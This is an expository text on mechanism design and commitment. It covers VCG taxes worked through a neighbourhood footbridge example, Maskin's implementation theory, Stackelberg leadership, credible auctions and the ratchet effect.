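In a second-price auction, rivals' bids set the price a bidder faces, and her own bid only determines whether she buys. Every dominant-strategy incentive-compatible mechanism has this form. The other agents' reports fix a menu with a price for each decision an agent could bring about, and the agent gets the item that is best for it according to its own report. Economists call this the taxation principle, because a tax schedule also attaches a price to each choice and lets people choose.

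Nisan's proof starts with a case where two reports by an agent lead to the same decision at different prices. If the agent's true type called for the more expensive report, the agent would make the cheaper one instead. The price under truthful rules can therefore depend on the decision but not otherwise on the agent's report. Similarly, if reporting truthfully gave an agent anything other than its favourite decision at those prices, the agent would make whatever report led to the favourite. Conversely, if an agent can't change its menu of decisions and prices, and reporting truthfully gets it its favourite item on that menu, no lie can improve on that.

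The door-to-door collection for the footbridge fails this test because Anna would have paid 15 less for the same bridge if she had reported 45 instead of 60.

### Pricing the effect on others

With the right prices, the item that an agent likes best is also the one that is best for the group. Agent *i* ranks decisions by $v_i(x)-p_i(x)$, its own value minus the price. The social objective ranks them by $v_i(x)$ plus everyone else's values. The two rankings agree if each decision is cheaper for agent *i* by exactly as much as the others value it:

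$$p_i(x)=h_i-\sum_{j\ne i}\hat v_j(x).$$

Here $\hat v_j$ is the value that agent *j* reports, and $h_i$ is any amount that agent *i*'s report doesn't affect. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism chooses the decision with the highest total reported value and charges these prices. Milgrom (2012), in *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves Mechanisms*, traces it to Vickrey's work on bidders competing for goods and to papers by Edward Clarke (1971) and Theodore Groves (1973) on public projects such as bridges.

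To see why truth is dominant, subtract the price from the agent's value. Its payoff is

$$v_i(x)+\sum_{j\ne i}\hat v_j(x)-h_i.$$

The agent cannot change $h_i$ or the others' reports, so its report matters only through the decision *x*. If it reports truthfully, the mechanism chooses the *x* that maximises the sum of the first two terms, which is what the agent wants. If it lies, the mechanism maximises a different sum. The agent can therefore do no better than report truthfully, even if the others' reports are false.

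Clarke's choice of $h_i$ is the highest total value the others could have had if the mechanism had ignored agent *i*. The payment is then

$$p_i=\max_y\sum_{j\ne i}\hat v_j(y)-\sum_{j\ne i}\hat v_j(x),$$

which is the loss that the agent's report causes the others. An agent whose report changes the decision is pivotal and pays for the change, while anyone else pays nothing. In an auction of one painting, the winner deprives the next-highest bidder of it and so pays that bidder's value, which gives the second-price auction. Nisan shows that as long as values can vary continuously, designers who want the decision with the highest total value and dominant truth-telling are free to vary only $h_i$.

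### The footbridge under VCG

Suppose Anna, Ben and Carl agree to use VCG to decide whether to build the bridge, and to pay 30 each if they do. Each neighbour's net value is the bridge's value to them minus their share of the cost.

| | Value | Net value | Others' net total | Tax | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 60 | 30 | −10 | 10 | 20 |
| Ben | 35 | 5 | 15 | 0 | 5 |
| Carl | 15 | −15 | 35 | 0 | −15 |

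The net values add up to 20, so they build the bridge. Without Anna, the total would be −10 and the bridge would not be built, so she is pivotal and pays a tax of 10 on top of her 30. Ben and Carl are not pivotal, because the bridge would go ahead without either of them.

Anna gains nothing by exaggerating, since her report doesn't affect her tax as long as the bridge goes ahead. If she reported less than 40, she would stop the bridge and lose her gain of 20.

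Carl would like to stop the bridge. Reporting that it is worth nothing to him would not be enough, because his net value would be −30 and the others' combined net value is 35. He would have to claim that the bridge would harm him by more than 5. That report would be pivotal, and his tax would be 35, the amount that Anna and Ben lose without the bridge. His menu is therefore to have the bridge and lose 15 or to have no bridge and lose 35, and reporting truthfully gets him the smaller loss.

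These rules have two drawbacks. The first is that the 10 Anna pays has to leave the group. If Ben and Carl split it equally, Ben could gain by reporting a value of 25 instead of 35. The bridge would still go ahead, because the reported net values would add up to 10, but Anna's tax would rise to 20 and Ben's half of it from 5 to 10. To keep Ben honest, the neighbours must give the money to an outsider or waste it, which halves their total gain from 20 to 10.

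The second drawback is that Carl ends up 15 worse off than with no bridge and would refuse to take part if he could. The neighbours can avoid this by dropping the equal shares and charging each person only the part of the cost that the others' values don't cover. Anna then pays 40, Ben 15 and Carl nothing. Nobody loses and telling the truth is still a dominant strategy, but the payments total only 55, so someone else has to pay the remaining 35. The conflict between truthful reporting, willing participation and covering the full cost is a general one.

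Dominance also protects only against agents who lie without colluding. If Ben reported 50 instead of 35, the net total without Anna would be 5, and she would no longer be pivotal. The lie would cost Ben nothing and save Anna 10, so she could pay him to lie.

### Keeping the money in the group

Ben can raise Anna's tax because the mechanism calculates it from his report. d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, and independently Kenneth Arrow, proposed calculating it from a prior instead. In their expected-externality mechanism, each agent pays for the harm its report is expected to do to the others, or receives the expected benefit. The others can share the money without gaining a reason to lie, because their actual reports don't affect the amount.

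For example, suppose everyone believes that Anna's value is equally likely to be 60 or 35 and that Ben's is, independently, equally likely to be 35 or 25. Everyone also knows that Carl's value is 15. The bridge is worth building only if Anna's value is 60. If it is built and the cost is split equally, Ben and Carl lose a combined 10 if Ben's value is 35, and 20 if it is 25. Their average combined loss is 15, so Anna pays 15 if she reports 60 and nothing if she reports 35. Ben and Carl each receive half of her payment.

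If the bridge were worth only 35 to Anna, she would still gain 5 after paying her share of the cost, so without the extra payment she would claim 60. The charge of 15 removes this incentive to exaggerate. Ben can no longer affect what Anna pays, and his report doesn't change the decision. With the neighbours' actual values, Anna gains 15, Ben gains 12.5 and Carl loses 7.5, so the full gain of 20 stays in the group.

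In general, let $G_i(\theta_i)$ be the total value that the others can expect from the decision when agent *i* reports $\theta_i$. Agent *i* receives

$$t_i=G_i(\theta_i)-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k\ne i}G_k(\theta_k).$$

Each agent receives its full *G*, and the other *n* − 1 agents pay equal shares of it, so the transfers always add up to zero. (In the example, the formula would also move some fixed sums between the neighbours, whatever they report.) An agent that expects the others to be truthful expects its own value plus theirs, minus an amount it can't influence. As in VCG, reporting truthfully maximizes that sum, though now only on average.

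The basic version requires that an agent can't infer anything about the others' types from its own. d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet also prove that the budget can be balanced under a wider range of beliefs when there are finitely many types. Either way, the rules now depend on a prior, and the mechanism doesn't ensure that everyone is willing to take part, since Carl is still worse off than he would be without the bridge.

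Agents can also gain by lying together. Csóka describes a project that is worth either 10 or −6 to each of three agents, with equal probability. Suppose it is worth −6 to the first and third agents and 10 to the second. If all three report truthfully, the project does not go ahead. If the first two each report 10, it does, and their joint payoff after transfers rises from 1 to 6 while the third agent's falls from −1 to −8.

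Csóka proposes a remedy that takes the reports in a fixed order. Whenever a report raises another agent's expected payoff, that agent pays the reporter the increase. If the report lowers it, the reporter compensates that agent. These transfers also add up to zero. In the example, a truthful agent expects 3 before learning its own type, whatever the others report. Since the three can expect at most 9 in total, no pair can gain at the expense of an honest third agent.

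### When agents know one another's types

Neighbours often know one another's circumstances better than any official does. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carl all know the three values but the designer doesn't. The designer could ask each of them for all three values and ignore a lone dissenter. If two of them tell the truth, the third can't change the outcome, so telling the truth is an equilibrium. But Maskin and Sjostrom (2002) point out in *Implementation Theory* that such a scheme also has many untruthful equilibria. If all three tell the same lie, none of them can change the outcome alone, so the scheme achieves only partial implementation.

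Full implementation requires that, for each possible combination of agents' types, the equilibrium outcomes are exactly those the designer wants for that combination.

Maskin illustrates this with an authority that must choose one source of energy for two consumers, Alice and Bob. The consumers know whether they are in state 1, where they care mostly about the present, or state 2, where they care more about the future, but the authority doesn't. Their rankings, from best to worst, are as follows.

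| Consumer and state | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, state 1 | gas | oil | coal | nuclear |
| Alice, state 2 | nuclear | gas | coal | oil |
| Bob, state 1 | nuclear | oil | coal | gas |
| Bob, state 2 | oil | gas | coal | nuclear |

The authority wants the source that both rank second, which is oil in state 1 and gas in state 2. Suppose it asks Alice and Bob which state they are in and tosses a coin when they disagree. Alice always answers "2" because she prefers gas to oil in both states, and Bob always answers "1" because he prefers oil to gas in both. They therefore always disagree, and the authority gets the right source only half the time.

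A mechanism that doesn't refer to the state works better. Alice chooses Top or Bottom while Bob chooses Left or Right. Top and Left give oil, Top and Right coal, Bottom and Left nuclear power, and Bottom and Right gas. In state 1, Left is dominant for Bob, and Alice's best response is Top, so they get oil. In state 2, Bottom is dominant for Alice, and Bob's best response is Right, so they get gas. Each state has only one equilibrium, and it gives the desired result.

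Maskin found that full implementation in Nash equilibrium is possible only for goals that satisfy a condition called monotonicity. If an outcome is desirable in one state and doesn't fall relative to any alternative in anyone's ranking when the state changes, monotonicity requires that it remain desirable. The authority's goal satisfies this condition. Oil stops being desirable in state 2, but monotonicity allows this because oil has fallen below coal and nuclear power in Alice's ranking.

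Suppose state 2 is changed so that Bob's ranking is the same as in state 1 and Alice's differs only in that coal and nuclear power swap places. If the authority wants nuclear power in this new state, no mechanism can fully implement its goal. Any mechanism that works in state 1 has an equilibrium there that yields oil. The options that each consumer prefers to oil are the same in the new state, so neither gains by departing from that equilibrium, and oil is still an equilibrium outcome.

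Maskin proved that with at least three agents, a monotonic goal is fully implementable if it also satisfies "no veto power", meaning that an outcome counts as desirable whenever all agents, or all but one, rank it first. This condition usually holds automatically when outcomes include payments, because each agent would most like to receive everyone else's money, so no two agents rank the same outcome first.

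The proof constructs rules under which the agents check one another. Each agent announces a state, an outcome and a whole number from 1 to *n*, where *n* is the number of agents. If all agents announce the same state and outcome, and that outcome is desirable in that state, it takes effect. If exactly one agent dissents from such a consensus, that agent can replace the agreed outcome, but only with one that would leave it no better off in the state the others announced.

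Suppose the neighbours want to build the bridge, with payments of 50, 30 and 10, if their values are 60, 35 and 15, but not if Anna's value is only 35. Her value is in fact 35, but all three have announced that it is 60. Anna would have to pay 50 for something worth 35 to her, so she dissents and asks for no bridge and no payments. The rules allow this request because it would leave her 10 worse off if her value really were 60. Since her value is 35, the request leaves her 15 better off, so the false consensus is not an equilibrium.

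The opposite lie also fails. If Anna's value is 60 but all three have announced 35, she can ask for the bridge on the original terms. The rules allow this request because someone with a value of 35 would lose 15 from it. Anna would gain 10 from it. When the others are telling the truth, no permitted request makes her better off, so the true consensus holds.

Monotonicity guarantees that someone can object to a harmful lie. If the agents agree on a false report that leads to an outcome that is undesirable in the true state, at least one of them must prefer some alternative that they would not prefer if the report were true. That agent can object by asking for the alternative.

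When more than one agent departs from the consensus, the sum of the agents' whole numbers determines whose announced outcome takes effect, and any agent can make itself the winner by changing its own number. If even one agent dissents, each of the others can therefore depart from the consensus too and get its favourite outcome. Such a situation can be an equilibrium only if all of these agents already have their favourite, in which case the no-veto-power condition ensures that the outcome is desirable.

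Maskin explains that having three agents helps because a lone dissenter stands out against two who agree. With only two, the designer may be unable to tell which one departed from the equilibrium. Maskin and Sjostrom don't intend the rules in the proof to be realistic, and expect designers to look for much simpler ones in practice. They also report that many goals that fail monotonicity become attainable if the agents move in turn, or if the designer will accept getting the desired outcome with probability close to one.

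## Is a mechanism itself a commitment?

Incentive-compatible rules work only if the agents expect someone to apply them. Anna reports that the footbridge is worth 60 to her because she expects to pay a tax of 10. If she thought the collector might use her answer to take her whole gain, she would report less. The designer therefore has to bind itself to the rules before the agents send their messages, just as a leader commits before its followers respond.

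Conitzer and Sandholm call mechanism design an implicit leadership situation. Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer write in *Commitment and Extortion* (2007) that a mechanism "could be seen as a set of commitments" that steers the players' behaviour. On this view, leadership and mechanisms are both commitments, and they differ in how much the leader's choices depend on what the followers do or say.

### Committing to a response

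In Germeier's hierarchical game Γ₁, the leader commits to a single action, while in Γ₂ she commits to a response to each action the follower might take.

A small game from Harrenstein and colleagues shows what the rule adds. The rows are the follower's actions, and the leader's payoff comes first.

| Follower's action | Leader plays Left | Leader plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 3, 1 | 1, 3 |

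If the leader commits to Left, the follower plays Top and she gets 2. If she commits to Right, he plays Bottom and she gets 1. She can do better by committing to play Left three quarters of the time. Both of his actions then give him an average of 1.5, and she averages 2.5 if he chooses Bottom.

She can get 3 by announcing a rule that she will answer Top with Right and Bottom with Left. The follower then gets 0 from Top and 1 from Bottom, so he plays Bottom. The rule includes a threat she would rather not carry out, because answering Top with Right gives her 0 instead of 2. If he doubted the threat, he would play Top.

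Germeier's theorem of 1971 gives the most that a leader can guarantee herself in Γ₂. It begins with the payoff *s* that the follower can secure even if she does her worst to him:

$$s=\max_{y}\min_{x}u_F(x,y).$$

Here *x* is the leader's action and *y* the follower's. Let *E* be the set of his actions that secure *s*. The leader's guaranteed payoff is then

$$G_2=\max\{K,M\},\qquad K=\sup_{u_F(x,y)>s}u_L(x,y),\qquad M=\min_{y\in E}\max_{x}u_L(x,y).$$

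*K* comes from rewarding and punishing. The leader picks the outcome she likes best among those that give the follower more than *s*. She promises to do her part if he does his, and to minimize his payoff if he does anything else. He complies because no other action can give him more than *s*. *M* comes from a strategy in which she punishes every action outside *E* and plays her best response to any action inside it.

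In the prisoners' dilemma, *s* is 20, *K* is 30 and *M* is 20, so the leader uses the first method, answering friendliness with friendliness and aggression with aggression. In the game above, the follower can secure only 1, by playing Bottom. In the outcomes that give him more than 1, the leader gets at most 2, so *K* is 2. Her best answer to Bottom gives her 3, so *M* is 3 and she uses the second method.

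Germeier assumed that the follower might break ties against the leader, so *K* covers only outcomes that give the follower strictly more than *s*. Novikov points out that Burkov's school assumed, as theorists of Stackelberg games usually do, that he would break ties in her favor. The difference matters little when the leader can pay. In a simple employment contract, she pays the worker just enough to compensate him for the planned work if he does it, and nothing otherwise. This leaves him indifferent between doing the work and not, but a tiny bonus breaks the tie. Western economists call this a forcing contract, and Novikov treats it as a special case of Germeier's theorem.

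More elaborate reactions would not help the leader further. In the game Γ₃, the follower has a response rule of his own, and the leader announces how she will react to it. According to Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Game with a hierarchy structure*, she can guarantee at least as much in Γ₂ as in Γ₃. Adding more layers of reactions only reproduces the value of Γ₂ or Γ₃.

### Committing to an outcome for every message

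To reward and punish in this way, the leader must know the follower's payoffs, because otherwise she cannot work out what payoff he can secure or which punishment would hurt him. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics describes a version for a leader who knows only a list of payoff functions that the follower might have. The follower reports which one is his, and her rule depends on both his report and his action.

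In an ordinary mechanism, the rule depends on messages alone. The footbridge gives an example of each kind of commitment.

| What the leader announces | Example |
|---|---|
| An action | Anna pays 42 in advance |
| A response to the others' actions | Anna pays 40 if Ben pays 35 and Carl pays 15, and nothing otherwise |
| An outcome for every combination of messages | The collector builds the bridge if the reported values total at least 90, and charges VCG taxes |

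Myerson put all of these into one framework in 1982. In his generalised principal-agent problem, a principal faces agents who have private types and also choose private actions. She asks the agents for their types, then chooses her own action *x* and privately recommends an action $a_i$ to each agent *i*. Her commitment is a function $\pi(x,a\mid\theta)$, which gives the probability of each combination of her action and the recommendations when the agents report the types $\theta$. It has to satisfy one kind of constraint:

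$$\sum_{\theta_{-i}}P(\theta_{-i}\mid\theta_i)\sum_{x,a}\pi(x,a\mid\theta)\,u_i(x,a,\theta)\ \ge\ \sum_{\theta_{-i}}P(\theta_{-i}\mid\theta_i)\sum_{x,a}\pi(x,a\mid\theta'_i,\theta_{-i})\,u_i\big(x,\delta_i(a_i),a_{-i},\theta\big).$$

The left side is agent *i*'s expected payoff from being honest and obedient. The right side is its expected payoff from reporting the false type $\theta'_i$ and replacing each recommended action $a_i$ with some other action $\delta_i(a_i)$. The inequality must hold for every false report and every pattern of disobedience, so agents cannot gain by lying, disobeying, or doing both.

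If the agents have no private types, they have nothing to report, and the principal is a leader who commits to a mixture and makes private recommendations, like the manager of the wildlife refuge. If the agents have no actions of their own, the principal has nothing to recommend, and the constraint becomes Bayesian incentive compatibility. In both cases, a linear program finds the principal's best commitment if there are finitely many types and actions.

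The framework does not specify whose objective the principal serves. A Stackelberg leader serves her own, while a designer may be an outsider who cares about the group. But many designers are also self-interested. A seller may choose the rules of an auction to maximise her revenue, just as von Stackelberg's leading firm chooses its output to maximise its profit.

Even a collector who cares only about the neighbours' total payoff needs to be able to commit to the rules. Suppose the reports are in, the bridge will go ahead, and Anna owes a tax of 10, which the rules require the collector to send out of the group. Returning the money to the neighbours would now make them better off. But if Ben expects a share when he reports, he again has a reason to understate his value, so the collector must be able to send the money away even though the neighbours would rather keep it.

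### Leaving an item unsold

A seller who wants revenue has a stronger reason to break her own rules. Suppose she sells a painting in a second-price auction with two bidders, whose independent values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The price is the lower of the two values, which averages 1/3.

She can raise this by setting a reserve price of 1/2, below which she will not sell. Half the time, exactly one bidder has a value above the reserve, and that bidder pays 1/2. A quarter of the time both do, and the lower value then averages 2/3. Her expected revenue is

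$$\frac12\cdot\frac12+\frac14\cdot\frac23=\frac{5}{12}.$$

In the remaining quarter of cases, nobody buys the painting. The higher of the two values then averages 1/3, so the reserve reduces the group's total gain by an average of 1/12 across all cases. On average, the seller gains 1/12 and the bidders together lose 1/6.

If the painting doesn't sell, the seller will want to auction it again without a reserve, since any price is better than none. Suppose the bidders know that she will do this straight away. If both wait for the second auction, a bidder with value *v* can expect to gain *v*²/2 there. A bidder who bids in the first auction while the other waits gets the painting for 1/2 and gains *v* − 1/2. Waiting is better by

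$$\frac{v^2}{2}-\Big(v-\frac12\Big)=\frac{(1-v)^2}{2},$$

which is positive for every value below 1. Both bidders therefore wait, and the seller's expected revenue falls back to 1/3. The reserve is worth something to her only if she can leave the painting unsold, or at least make waiting costly.

In *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, Doval and Skreta (2020) find the same pattern in earlier research on reserve prices and on monopolists selling durable goods, where sellers who cannot commit earn less. In some models of durable goods, a monopolist loses nearly all its profit because customers know it will cut the price for those who wait.

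### Bids that nobody made

The seller can also cheat during the auction. Suppose the two bids in a second-price auction are 100 and 60. The seller should charge the winner 60, but she could claim that someone else bid 99 and charge that instead. The winner cannot tell the difference, because he would have paid 99 if that bid had been real.

*Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) gives evidence that auctioneers sometimes break their own rules. A Connecticut auctioneer admitted to charging a trusting elderly customer his full mail bid on every lot, even when the next bid was much lower. A trade newsletter reported that some online advertising exchanges were raising their minimum prices after seeing the bids.

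Bidders who expect the operator to cheat in this way will treat a second-price auction as one in which they pay their own bid. With two bidders whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each then bids half their value. The winning bid averages 1/3, the same revenue as an honest second-price auction without a reserve. The operator gains nothing from cheating when everyone expects it, and the bidders no longer have a dominant strategy.

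To study which auctions avoid the problem, Akbarpour and Li model an auctioneer who talks to each bidder privately, as if by telephone. She may break the rules as long as everything each bidder sees has an innocent explanation. Write $S_0$ for following the rules and $\hat S_0$ for a deviation, and let $o_i$ be everything that bidder *i* observes, including messages, whether he wins and what he pays. The deviation is safe if, for every bidder and every combination of types $\theta$, there are types $\hat\theta_{-i}$ for the other bidders such that

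$$o_i(\hat S_0,\theta)=o_i\big(S_0,(\theta_i,\hat\theta_{-i})\big).$$

A mechanism is credible if no safe deviation gives the auctioneer a higher expected payoff than following the rules. This definition extends Hurwicz's incentive compatibility from the agents, who can cheat by misrepresenting their own preferences, to the auctioneer, who can cheat by misrepresenting other people's.

Akbarpour and Li then prove that no revenue-maximising auction can be static, strategy-proof and credible at once. An auction is static if each bidder acts once, without learning anything about the others' bids, and strategy-proof if truthful bidding is a dominant strategy. The result holds when only the winner pays and the bidders' values are independent draws from the same distribution, which must meet a standard regularity condition. Each of the familiar auctions, with the best reserve price, has two of the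 three properties.

| Auction | Static | Strategy-proof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

In a static auction, strategy-proofness conflicts with credibility. Strategy-proofness requires that a winner's price depend on the other bids and not on his own. But the auctioneer sees all the bids before she sets the price. If different rival bids would lead to different prices for the same winner, she can always misreport the rival bids to justify the highest price. In a credible static auction, then, the price can depend only on the winner's own bid. The first-price auction meets this condition, and the auctioneer cannot do better than sell to the highest bidder at the price he offered.

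An ascending auction avoids the conflict because the auctioneer doesn't learn the most the winner would pay. The price rises until only one bidder remains. If the runner-up drops out at 60, the auctioneer knows that the winner is willing to pay 60, but not that he would go to 100. She can pretend that a rival is still bidding and let the price rise further, but the winner may then drop out and leave her without a sale.

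In the painting example, she never gains by taking this risk. Suppose the runner-up drops out at a price *p* of at least 1/2. The winner's value is then equally likely to lie anywhere between *p* and 1. If the auctioneer pushes the price up to *q*, he stays with probability (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), so she expects

$$\frac{q(1-q)}{1-p}.$$

This falls as *q* rises above 1/2, so she does best to stop at *p*. Below 1/2 she would want to raise the price, but the reserve already keeps it at 1/2 or higher. The optimal reserve therefore also makes the auction credible.

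These results qualify the revelation principle. Turning an ascending auction into a direct mechanism gives a second-price auction, with the same winner and the same price. The two are equivalent if the auctioneer is sure to follow the rules. If she might break them, the direct mechanism is worse because it gives her information she can exploit. A designer who examines only direct mechanisms can therefore miss the best credible mechanism.

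The footbridge has the same weakness. Anna's VCG tax is 10 because Ben and Carl together value the bridge at 50, which is 10 less than their combined share of the cost. A collector who wanted to keep the tax could tell her that they valued it at only 31 and charge her 29. Anna would still gain 1, and she could discover the lie only by asking her neighbours. In the voluntary collection, everyone pays what they have pledged, so the collector cannot raise one neighbour's payment by lying about another's pledge.

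Credibility in Akbarpour and Li's sense covers only cheating during the auction. Their model does not let the auctioneer start again after a failed sale, so it assumes the commitment that makes a reserve price work.

### Replies to the trilemma

The trilemma gets worse if the seller also has private information. In *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions*, Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025) study a seller who alone knows her cost, meaning what keeping the item is worth to her. In their example, each of two bidders values the item at 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the seller's cost is 0 or 0.7. Her best reserve price is 1 if her cost is 0, and 2 if it is 0.7.

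Suppose the seller's cost is 0 and she holds a first-price auction. She tells the first bidder that the reserve is 1, and he bids 5/3, as a bidder with a value of 2 would in equilibrium. If she follows the rules, she gets 5/3 whatever the second bidder does. But she can tell the second bidder that the reserve is 2. Half the time he accepts and pays 2, and otherwise she sells to the first bidder for 5/3. Her expected revenue rises to 11/6, and neither bidder can detect the lie because neither knows her cost.

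Banchio and colleagues prove that when values and costs can vary continuously, no static auction in this setting is both optimal and credible, even among auctions that are not strategy-proof. The ascending auction is still both. When the seller can return to the first bidder, she does better by asking the second to beat the first's price and letting the two compete than by inventing a high reserve. A descending auction may not be credible, because after several refusals the seller may want to offer the last bidder a lower reserve while pretending that he is among the first.

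Publicly announcing the reserve makes the first-price auction credible again, since the seller can no longer quote different reserves to different bidders. Private communication is a strong assumption, and weakening it is one of the main ways around the trilemma. But Banchio and colleagues note that the seller might still collude with one bidder before the announcement, and the ascending auction is immune to this as well.

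Cryptography offers another way. In a scheme by Ferreira and Weinberg, each bidder first submits a deposit and a sealed digital bid that nobody else can read and nobody can alter. Once all the bids are in, the bidders open them, and anyone who refuses loses the deposit. The auctioneer can still submit fake bids, but she has to choose them before seeing the real ones, and if a fake bid turns out too high, she loses the deposit by refusing to open it. The scheme is consistent with the trilemma because it takes two rounds and so is not static.

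*Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026) summarises when this approach works. The auction is credible, strategy-proof and revenue-maximising if the distribution of values is "strongly regular", which limits how likely extremely high values are. Later work extended this result to any channel on which everyone sees the same messages, and to sales with several winners if the permitted sets of winners form a matroid, as when several identical items are sold to bidders who each want one. The auction is not credible for more complicated combinations of winners.

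Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, propose using secure hardware to make an auctioneer forget the losing bids. The hardware runs a program in isolation and lets outsiders check which program it is. If that program deletes the losing bids, the auctioneer cannot use them to raise the price. Schlegel and Sun suggest that AI agents running on such hardware could make similar commitments in negotiations, which people cannot do because they cannot prove that they have forgotten something. Users still have to trust the hardware, though, and attackers have sometimes extracted secrets from this kind of hardware, for example by measuring how long its operations take.

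### Revising the rules later

A designer who deals with the same agents repeatedly may follow the rules in each round and still lose their trust by changing the rules between rounds. A factory that exceeds its production target shows the planner that it could have produced more, so the planner raises the next target. If managers foresee this, they hold production down. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Novikov credits Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole with analysing it as a problem of planning without commitment.

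The effect also appears in ordinary trade. Suppose a firm rents a machine to one customer for two years. The machine is worth 10 a year to the customer with probability 3/4, and 6 a year otherwise. Only the customer knows the value. If the firm can commit to a price of 10 in both years, its expected revenue is 7.5 a year, or 15 in all, assuming an indifferent customer rents. A price of 6 in both years would bring in only 12.

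Now suppose the firm sets each year's price separately. If every high-value customer rented at 10 in the first year, the firm would infer from a refusal that the customer had the low value, and it would lower the price to 6. A high-value customer would therefore refuse, to gain 4 in the second year. To get all high-value customers to reveal themselves, the firm would have to charge at most 6 in the first year, so that they gain at least 4 then. The low-value customer would rent at that price too, so the firm would learn nothing. It can then charge 6 in the first year and 10 in the second, for an expected total of 13.5, which is 1.5 less than it would earn if it could commit.

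The usual revelation principle fails here because it assumes agents can safely tell the designer their types. Doval and Skreta replace it with a version for designers who can commit to the current period's rules but not to later ones. The agent reports its type privately to the mechanism, and the designer sees only the resulting allocation and a public message, which is a probability distribution over the agent's possible types.

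A mechanism can take the agent's report and send the designer a message containing a probability distribution over the agent's private information. Such mechanisms can provably reproduce the outcome of any equilibrium between the designer and the agent. The agent reports truthfully, and the designer's belief after each message matches the distribution in it. These beliefs must average to the prior, and whatever the designer does next must be its best choice given its belief. By choosing the rules, the designer therefore also chooses how much it will learn.

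In the rental example, the firm will keep its price at 10 after a year without a rental only if it thinks the customer has the high value with probability at least 0.6. A mechanism can produce this belief by turning away half of the high-value customers at random in the first year, along with all the low-value ones. The high-value customers then have no reason to hide their value, since being turned away doesn't lead to a lower price. This mechanism brings in only 11.25 over the two years, so the firm would do better to charge 6 first and learn nothing. But Doval and Skreta show that a seller of a durable good who cannot commit to future prices sometimes earns more by rationing it than by posting a price.

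A partial commitment can be worse than none. In *The Limits of Limited Commitment*, Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2024) study leaders who can only narrow down their future actions. In one of their examples, two firms choose how much to produce. The leader earns 0.40 if she can commit to an exact quantity and about 0.12 if she cannot commit at all. Suppose instead that she has to choose between two sets of quantities, one running from 1/8 to 1/3 and the other containing everything else.

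The leader would like to choose the second set and produce 5/11, as she would without any commitment. But if she chooses that set, the follower may expect her to produce only 1/8 and so produce a lot himself. Her best response would then be about 0.23, which the set doesn't contain. The closest quantity in the set is 1/8, so she produces that, as he expected. To avoid this outcome, she chooses the first set, produces 1/3 and earns about 0.08. If she had also had the option of making no commitment, she could have secured 0.12.

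## What must the designer know?

A leader's commitment helps her only if she correctly predicts how the followers will respond, which requires knowing their payoffs. A designer of incentive-compatible rules can instead ask the agents for their types, but the rules still depend on other knowledge, sometimes including a prior over those types.

### A leader who is unsure of her followers

Anna got the footbridge by offering to pay 40 if Ben paid 35 and Carl paid 15. Now suppose she knows only that the bridge is worth 15 to Carl with probability 0.9 and 10 otherwise. If she demands 15 from him, she gains 20 nine times in ten and nothing otherwise, or 18 on average. If she demands 10, Carl always accepts, but she pays 45 herself and gains 15. She does better to demand 15, so one time in ten the bridge isn't built, even though it would have left the neighbours 15 better off in total.

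A more elaborate offer wouldn't help her. She could let Carl choose between a certain bridge at a high price and a bridge that goes ahead only with probability *r*, for which he would pay 10. If his value is 15, he gains 5*r* from the uncertain bridge, so she can charge him at most 15 − 5*r* for the certain one. Her average gain is then

$$0.9\,(20-5r)+0.1\,(15r)=18-3r,$$

which is highest when *r* is zero. Like the seller who sets a reserve price, Anna gives up some worthwhile trades to get better terms on the others.

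If Anna knew only that Carl's value was 10 or 15, and not the odds of each, she could demand 10, which has the best worst case. Novikov explains that the Moscow school traditionally treated uncertainty this way, assuming a set of possible types without a distribution and judging each rule by the least it guarantees. In this example, demanding 10 lowers Anna's average gain by 3, but the bridge always goes ahead and the neighbours' average total gain rises from 18 to 19.5.

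Caution matters more when a small mistake changes the follower's response. In the matrix game, the leader gets 3 + *p* from playing Top with probability *p*, but 2 less if the follower switches to Left, as *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) also shows. Suppose she isn't sure whether the follower gets 1 or 2/3 from Bottom and Right. If he gets 2/3, he switches to Left once *p* exceeds 0.4. Stopping at 0.4 gives her 3.4 in either case. Going to 0.5 gives her 3.5 if his payoff is 1 and 1.5 if it is 2/3, so she should do that only if she is more than 95% sure that it is 1.

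### Learning from responses

A leader who faces the same situation repeatedly can learn from the follower's choices. Most theory assumes that she knows all the payoffs, but *Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit To* (2019) points out that in security and wildlife protection she often knows nothing about the follower's payoffs beforehand. *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To* (Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala, 2009) introduced the first method for this case. In each round, the leader commits to a mixture and sees which action the follower chooses. She needs to learn only which of her mixtures lead to which response, not his exact payoffs.

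In the matrix game, the follower plays Right if the leader commits to always playing Bottom, and Left if the leader commits to always playing Top, so his response must switch at some probability of Top between 0 and 1. The leader tries the midpoint, observes the follower's response, and repeats this with the half that contains the switch. Ten trials locate the switch to within a thousandth.

With more actions, the leader's possible mixtures form a space of several dimensions, and the follower's responses divide it into regions with flat boundaries. The algorithm samples mixtures at random until it has a point in every region that isn't tiny. It then searches along lines between points with different responses to find where the boundaries lie. If the leader has *d* actions, *d* suitable points determine a boundary. Once she has all the boundaries, she can solve one linear program for each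 of the follower's actions, as if she had known his payoffs from the start. The number of rounds grows in proportion to

$$Fk\log k+dk^2L,$$

where *k* is the number of the follower's actions, *L* measures the precision required, and 1/*F* is the smallest share of the space that a region may occupy and still count.

The weak point is *F*, because random sampling takes a long time to hit a small region. Later work reduced the number of rounds in special cases. For security games with *n* targets, an algorithm from 2014 needed about $n^{6.5}L$ observations, and *Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit To* needed only about $n^3L$. In general, though, the number of rounds can grow faster than any polynomial. *The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games* (2024) therefore aims for a polynomial number only when one side has a fixed number of actions.

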